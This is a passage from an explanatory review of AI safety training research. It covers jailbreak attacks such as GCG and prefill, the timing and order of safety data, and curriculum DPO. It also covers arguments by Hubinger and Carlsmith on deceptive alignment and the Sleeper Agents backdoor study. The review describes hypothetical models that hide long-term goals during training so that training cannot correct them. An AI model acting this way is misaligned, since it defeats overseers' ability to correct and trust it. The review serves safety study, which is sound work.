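| Refusals after the worst insertion | 2.7% | 5.9% | 6.5% | 21.2% |

Training on the worst insertion gave by far the best resistance to insertion attacks and nearly matched the prefill method on prefill attacks. It also helped against attacks that change the prompt, such as GCG, whose success rate on 200 harmful requests fell from 34.5% to 2.5%. But the baseline was the original chat model, not one with the same amount of ordinary safety training, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the drop came from the adversarial part of the training.

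### When safety data enters pretraining

Developers can also put safety data into pretraining. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens each. One run included safety data from the start, two added it after training only on safe text for the first 20% or 60% of the tokens, and another used only safe text throughout. The safety data consisted of harmful web pages rewritten to explain the dangers, and examples of refusals. One version of the data also included harmful text with a special marker scattered through it.

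The models then went through the same post-training, which included safety examples. Finally, the researchers fine-tuned them on school mathematics problems, because even harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals. At each stage, they measured how often harmful requests succeeded under ordinary sampling and under SafeBeam. SafeBeam keeps ten candidate answers and repeatedly discards the half that seem most likely to produce the harmful-text marker next.

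| Test | Safest start with ordinary sampling | Safest start with SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After instruction tuning | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After fine-tuning on mathematics | about 20% | 0% |
| GCG attack | no clear difference | 20% or 60% |

With ordinary sampling, the base model trained only on safe text was the least safe, so leaving out harmful material was not enough. SafeBeam relies on the model's ability to predict the marker, which may be why it usually worked best when training included the marker from the start. Sam and colleagues suggest that a later start works better with ordinary sampling because the model first needs to learn language and general knowledge, but they did not test this.

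The runs did not have equal amounts of safety data. The 0% run used the mixture containing it for all 600 billion tokens, the 20% run for the last 480 billion and the 60% run for the last 240 billion. Sam and colleagues argue that timing matters separately from quantity, because more safety data did not consistently make models safer. But there could be a best amount of safety data, and a later start could have come closer to it by chance. Also, once safety data was added to a run, it was used until the end, so we can't tell from the study whether the effects of early safety training would last if it stopped.

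Chance is another possible explanation. The paper describes no repeated pretraining runs, and its error bars for attack success appear to reflect only variation from sampling answers. Chang and colleagues found a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points between pretraining runs that used the same recipe, though they used different models and prompts. Repeating one of these runs would take about 5,000 GPU-hours.

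Sam and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to separate safe from harmful text using the models' internal activity. It worked best on models trained with safety data from the start, but those models were usually not the safest under ordinary sampling. A model can evidently represent the difference between safe and harmful text without reliably generating safe text.

### The last stretch of pretraining

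Lu and colleagues ran a cleaner test of training order. They took OLMo-2-1B, a one-billion-parameter model, after 49 billion tokens of pretraining and trained six copies on another 500 million tokens each. Each copy's tokens came from a different source, such as web pages, mathematics or safety text. The safety text consisted of harmful scenarios with unsafe draft answers and criticism of those answers. They then gave all six copies the same supervised fine-tuning and DPO, repeated with three seeds. The DPO data rewarded helpfulness and did not target refusals.

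After supervised fine-tuning, the copy trained on web text and the copy trained on safety text refused harmful requests about equally often. DPO then lowered the refusal rate by 32.2 percentage points in the web copy and 24.0 in the safety copy. Reinforcement learning on an arithmetic task lowered it by 16.9 points in the web copy and 6.1 in the safety copy, although both learned the arithmetic equally well. A safety test before the last stage would not have shown this difference.

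To isolate the effect of order, Lu and colleagues trained two more copies of the model on the same web text and safety text, one in each order. The table shows how many points each copy's refusal rate fell during DPO on three sets of harmful requests.

| Order | AdvBench | BeaverTails | XSTest-unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web text, then safety text | 2.6 | 25.2 | 34.8 |
| Safety text, then web text | 12.7 | 44.2 | 50.7 |

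Refusal was 15 points higher on average when the safety text came last. Both copies of the model were trained on the same data in the same amounts, so this is strong evidence that the order of training affects refusal.

The effect shrinks quickly as the preceding training gets longer. The benefit from the same 500 million tokens of safety text was 9.1 points when they were about 1% as large as the preceding training, 3.0 points at 0.1%, and 0.5 points at 0.01%. Even the 3.0-point benefit is uncertain, because the standard deviation between seeds was 4.5 points. If the effect depends on relative size, a model already trained on 4 trillion tokens would need about 40 billion tokens of safety text to get the benefit seen at 1%.

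More refusals don't necessarily mean more resistance to attack, and Lu and colleagues did not test jailbreaks. The safety copy also refused harmless requests more often, and classifier scores for the harmfulness of the answers differed at most weakly between the web and safety copies.

Released models can also lose some safety between training stages. Latif and colleagues tested checkpoints of OLMo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model, on SORRY-Bench, a set of harmful requests. The share of unsafe answers fell from 39.0% in the base model to 3.0% after supervised fine-tuning, then rose after DPO and was 3.9% at the end of reinforcement learning. On a second benchmark, the share rose from 4.8% after supervised fine-tuning to 9.8% at the end. The branch trained for longer reasoning also became less safe during DPO.

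Introducing data later in training isn't always better. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) argues that mixing post-training data into pretraining gives a model different features, which affects how much it retains through later training. This work concerns retention in general, not resistance to jailbreaks. Mixing data in from early on also differs from the approach of Lu and colleagues, who gave the model all the safety text first and then stopped.

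### Easy examples first

Order can matter within a single stage too. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, used DPO to train three models with 8 to 9 billion parameters on pairs of safe and unsafe answers, starting with the easy pairs. They used versions of the models without built-in refusals, so that any safety came from this training.

To rate a pair's difficulty, they let the model answer the request before training and compared its answer ŷ with the safe answer y⁺ and the unsafe answer y⁻:

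m = cos(ŷ, y⁺) − cos(ŷ, y⁻)

Here cos is the cosine similarity between embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of each answer. A high m means the model already answers much as it should, so the pair is easy.

The Staged-Competence method divides the sorted pairs into three stages. Each stage begins with its easiest pairs and gradually adds harder ones. After each of the first two stages, the method also updates the reference model, which DPO uses to limit how far training moves the model. Averaged over three models and three seeds, five jailbreak attacks had a success rate of 20.9% with Staged-Competence, compared with 37.4% with ordinary DPO.

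Only part of this drop comes from order. In one comparison, Kumar and colleagues sorted the pairs from easy to hard but otherwise used ordinary DPO. The table shows attack success for two of the attacks, averaged over the three models.

| Training | Prefill | GCG |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO, random order | 45.3% | 23.9% |
| Easy to hard | 40.8% | 18.9% |
| Gradually adding harder pairs, one stage | 33.2% | 14.6% |
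| Three stages with reference updates, random order within each | 34.9% | 19.4% |
| Staged-Competence | 22.6% | 8.8% |

Sorting alone lowered attack success by 4 to 5 percentage points, about a fifth of the full method's improvement against prefill attacks and a third of its improvement against GCG. The gain was uneven, and on Qwen3-8B sorting lowered the success rate of prefill attacks only from 60.0% to 59.3%.

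The rest of the improvement involves more than order. When harder pairs join gradually, the model trains on the easy ones more often because they are available for longer. Updating the reference model also lets training move the model further from its starting point. A run with the same updates but a random order throughout would show how much the curriculum adds.

Sorting the pairs also seems to make results more consistent. Across nine combinations of model and safety benchmark, the standard deviation between seeds averaged 3.3 points with random order and 1.2 points with sorted order. The seed sets the starting values of the trainable weights in both cases, but it affects the sequence of examples only when the order is random. The smaller spread with sorted order therefore suggests that the sequence causes much of the variation between runs, though three seeds per method are too few for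 a firm conclusion.

### Earlier exposure to harmful answers

*DANGERLENS* (Yang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of Qwen1.5 models. One model in each pair had only safety training, while the other was first trained on 1,000 harmful answers and then had the same safety training. After this training, both fulfilled fewer than 1% of 320 harmful requests. The researchers then fine-tuned both on harmful answers to see how quickly they stopped refusing.

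Let R be the share of harmful requests a model fulfils and q the number of harmful examples in the last stage. The increase for each model is

G(q) = R(after q examples) − R(before),

and the adjusted gap is

H(q) = G(q) for the exposed model − G(q) for the directly trained model.

For the models with 0.5 billion parameters, R rose with 200 examples from 0.4% to 25.4% in the exposed model and from 0.2% to 18.5% in the other. The adjusted gap, averaged over three runs, was therefore 25.0 − 18.3 = 6.7 points. The table gives the gaps in percentage points for all three model sizes.

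| Parameters | 200 examples | 400 | 600 | 800 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 6.7 | 4.4 | 6.9 | 7.0 | 2.7 |
| 4 billion | 12.1 | 10.0 | 7.4 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| 7 billion | 4.1 | 3.6 | 3.4 | 5.0 | 5.7 |

If we treat the exposed and direct runs as independent, the gap at 200 examples is more than four standard errors for the smallest model and about seven for the middle one. For the largest, it is less than one standard error because its runs varied widely. In the middle model, the gap had vanished by 800 examples, so its training history affected how quickly its refusals broke down but not how far they eventually did.

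The exposed models also trained on 1,000 extra harmful examples, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of order. Every training stage drew on the same 1,000 requests, so the exposed models were partly relearning answers they had already trained on. Using new harmful examples in the last stage would show whether the weakness extends beyond requests the models had already seen.

Yang and colleagues also looked for traces of the exposure before the last stage. They used a probe that translates a layer's activity into a list of the 20 vocabulary items it points to most strongly, and an automated judge counted the items that named a relevant harmful goal or method. In the 4-billion-parameter models, exposure added about one such item for every ten lists. The average count was higher with exposure at all three model sizes, but in the largest model it was lower for two of the eight kinds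 of harm.

### What happens to a model's goals?

These experiments measure behaviour and internal activity. In his talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger asks what adversarial training would do to the goals of a much more capable model. One of his examples is a game-playing program that learned to run to the right because the coin it was meant to collect was always at the right edge of the screen. Developers could correct this by moving the coin. Hubinger imagines that they do the same for every situation where a mistaken goal causes bad behaviour, until the model fully understands what they want. It could still have any of three kinds of goal:

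- The model has the same goal as its developers.
- Its goal is to find out what the developers want and do it.
- It has some other long-term goal and behaves well during training so that training won't change that goal. This is deceptive alignment.

All three models would behave perfectly in training, so testing their behaviour there could not distinguish them. The outcome would depend on which kind of model the training process tends to produce.

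If path dependence is high, the order in which the model learns things is crucial. If its goal becomes accurate before it knows that it is in training, becoming deceptive would not improve its performance, so the good goal should stay. Hubinger thinks this order is unlikely for a complex goal, because training would improve the model's goals and its knowledge of the world at the same time.

He argues that once the model understands its training, a simple change to its goal could be enough to make it deceptive. For example, a goal of collecting coins now could become a goal of collecting coins over the long term. The model would then have a reason to do whatever training rewards. Its training performance would no longer depend on its underlying goal, so further training would do little to correct that goal.

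If path dependence is low, the final model depends on the optimiser's general preferences, of which Hubinger considered two, simplicity and speed. A preference for simplicity favours deception, because "collect as many coins as possible" is simpler to specify than everything the developers want. But a deceptive model is slower, because it also has to work out what the developers want before acting. Hubinger leaned slightly towards low path dependence but took both possibilities seriously, and he regarded deceptive alignment as the default outcome of machine learning.

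The simplicity argument is weaker if every capable model represents what the developers want. A deceptive model needs this information to imitate a model that shares the developers' goal, so it would avoid only the added complexity of turning the information into a goal, which may be small.

### Adversarial training before the model knows it is in training

Carlsmith, in the report *Scheming AIs*, considers using adversarial training before a model has situational awareness, which includes knowing that it is in training. At that stage, a model with a bad goal would have no reason to hide it. Developers could give it opportunities to gain power, for example, and penalise it for taking them. Carlsmith sees several obstacles:

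- The tests might not cover all the bad goals a model could have. Carlsmith considers this the most important problem.
- Developers might not know when situational awareness begins, or be able to control it.
- A language model may already be close to situational awareness after pretraining, which leaves little time for such tests.
- A bad goal could form after the model becomes situationally aware.

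The task is even harder if later training can turn a harmless but inaccurate goal into a deceptive one. Developers would then have to get the goal nearly right before the model becomes situationally aware, so that training can more easily make a small correction to the goal than make the model deceptive.

Carlsmith also questions whether gradient descent would find Hubinger's simple change. Gradient descent adjusts the weights in small steps, each of which normally has to improve performance. Making a goal slightly more long-term might not improve performance until the goal is long-term enough to make deception worthwhile. Early training also pushes the model towards the intended goal, so correcting a small remaining error may be easier than creating a goal that motivates deception. But many different long-term goals could motivate deception, and one of them might be close to the model's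 current goal.

All of this assumes that the order of training has a lasting effect. Carlsmith points out that, with enough training, gradient descent might produce whichever kind of model it favours most. Early adversarial training would then make no difference to the final model. This could help as well as harm, because pressure towards faster computation might gradually remove a deceptive goal that had formed early.

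In *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*, Wheaton argues that the danger of deceptive alignment is small, assuming that developers will pretrain models on text and then train them to follow directions within ethical limits. Wheaton examines four properties that deceptive alignment requires, including goal-directed behaviour.

Adversarial training before a model develops situational awareness would help only if its effects lasted. Hebbar and Hubinger's worry about "shallow patches" applies here. In the order test by Lu and colleagues, for example, the same amount of safety text lost most of its protective effect when other text followed it. But that test measured how often a small model refused, and a model's goals might be more or less durable than its refusals.

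### Removing a planted behaviour

*Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues, tested whether safety training removes a hidden behaviour that researchers have planted in a model. The EA Crux Project's *Deceptive Alignment* reports that the behaviour survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback and adversarial training. These methods can therefore fail to remove a hidden behaviour, but the experiment provides little evidence of how often such a behaviour would arise in normal training, because the researchers put it there.

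Later experiments found that earlier training had lasting effects even without a planted trigger. Yang and colleagues' exposed models passed the same refusal test as the others, but at the two smaller sizes they returned to harmful answers faster. This effect is much weaker than a hidden behaviour that survives intact, because the difference appeared only after new harmful training.

Adversarial training can correct only the failures that its attacks trigger. In Lyu and colleagues' experiments, for example, training on harmful openings gave only partial protection against insertions later in the answer. If a behaviour appears only under a condition that the search for attacks never covers, more training of the same kind may not remove it.
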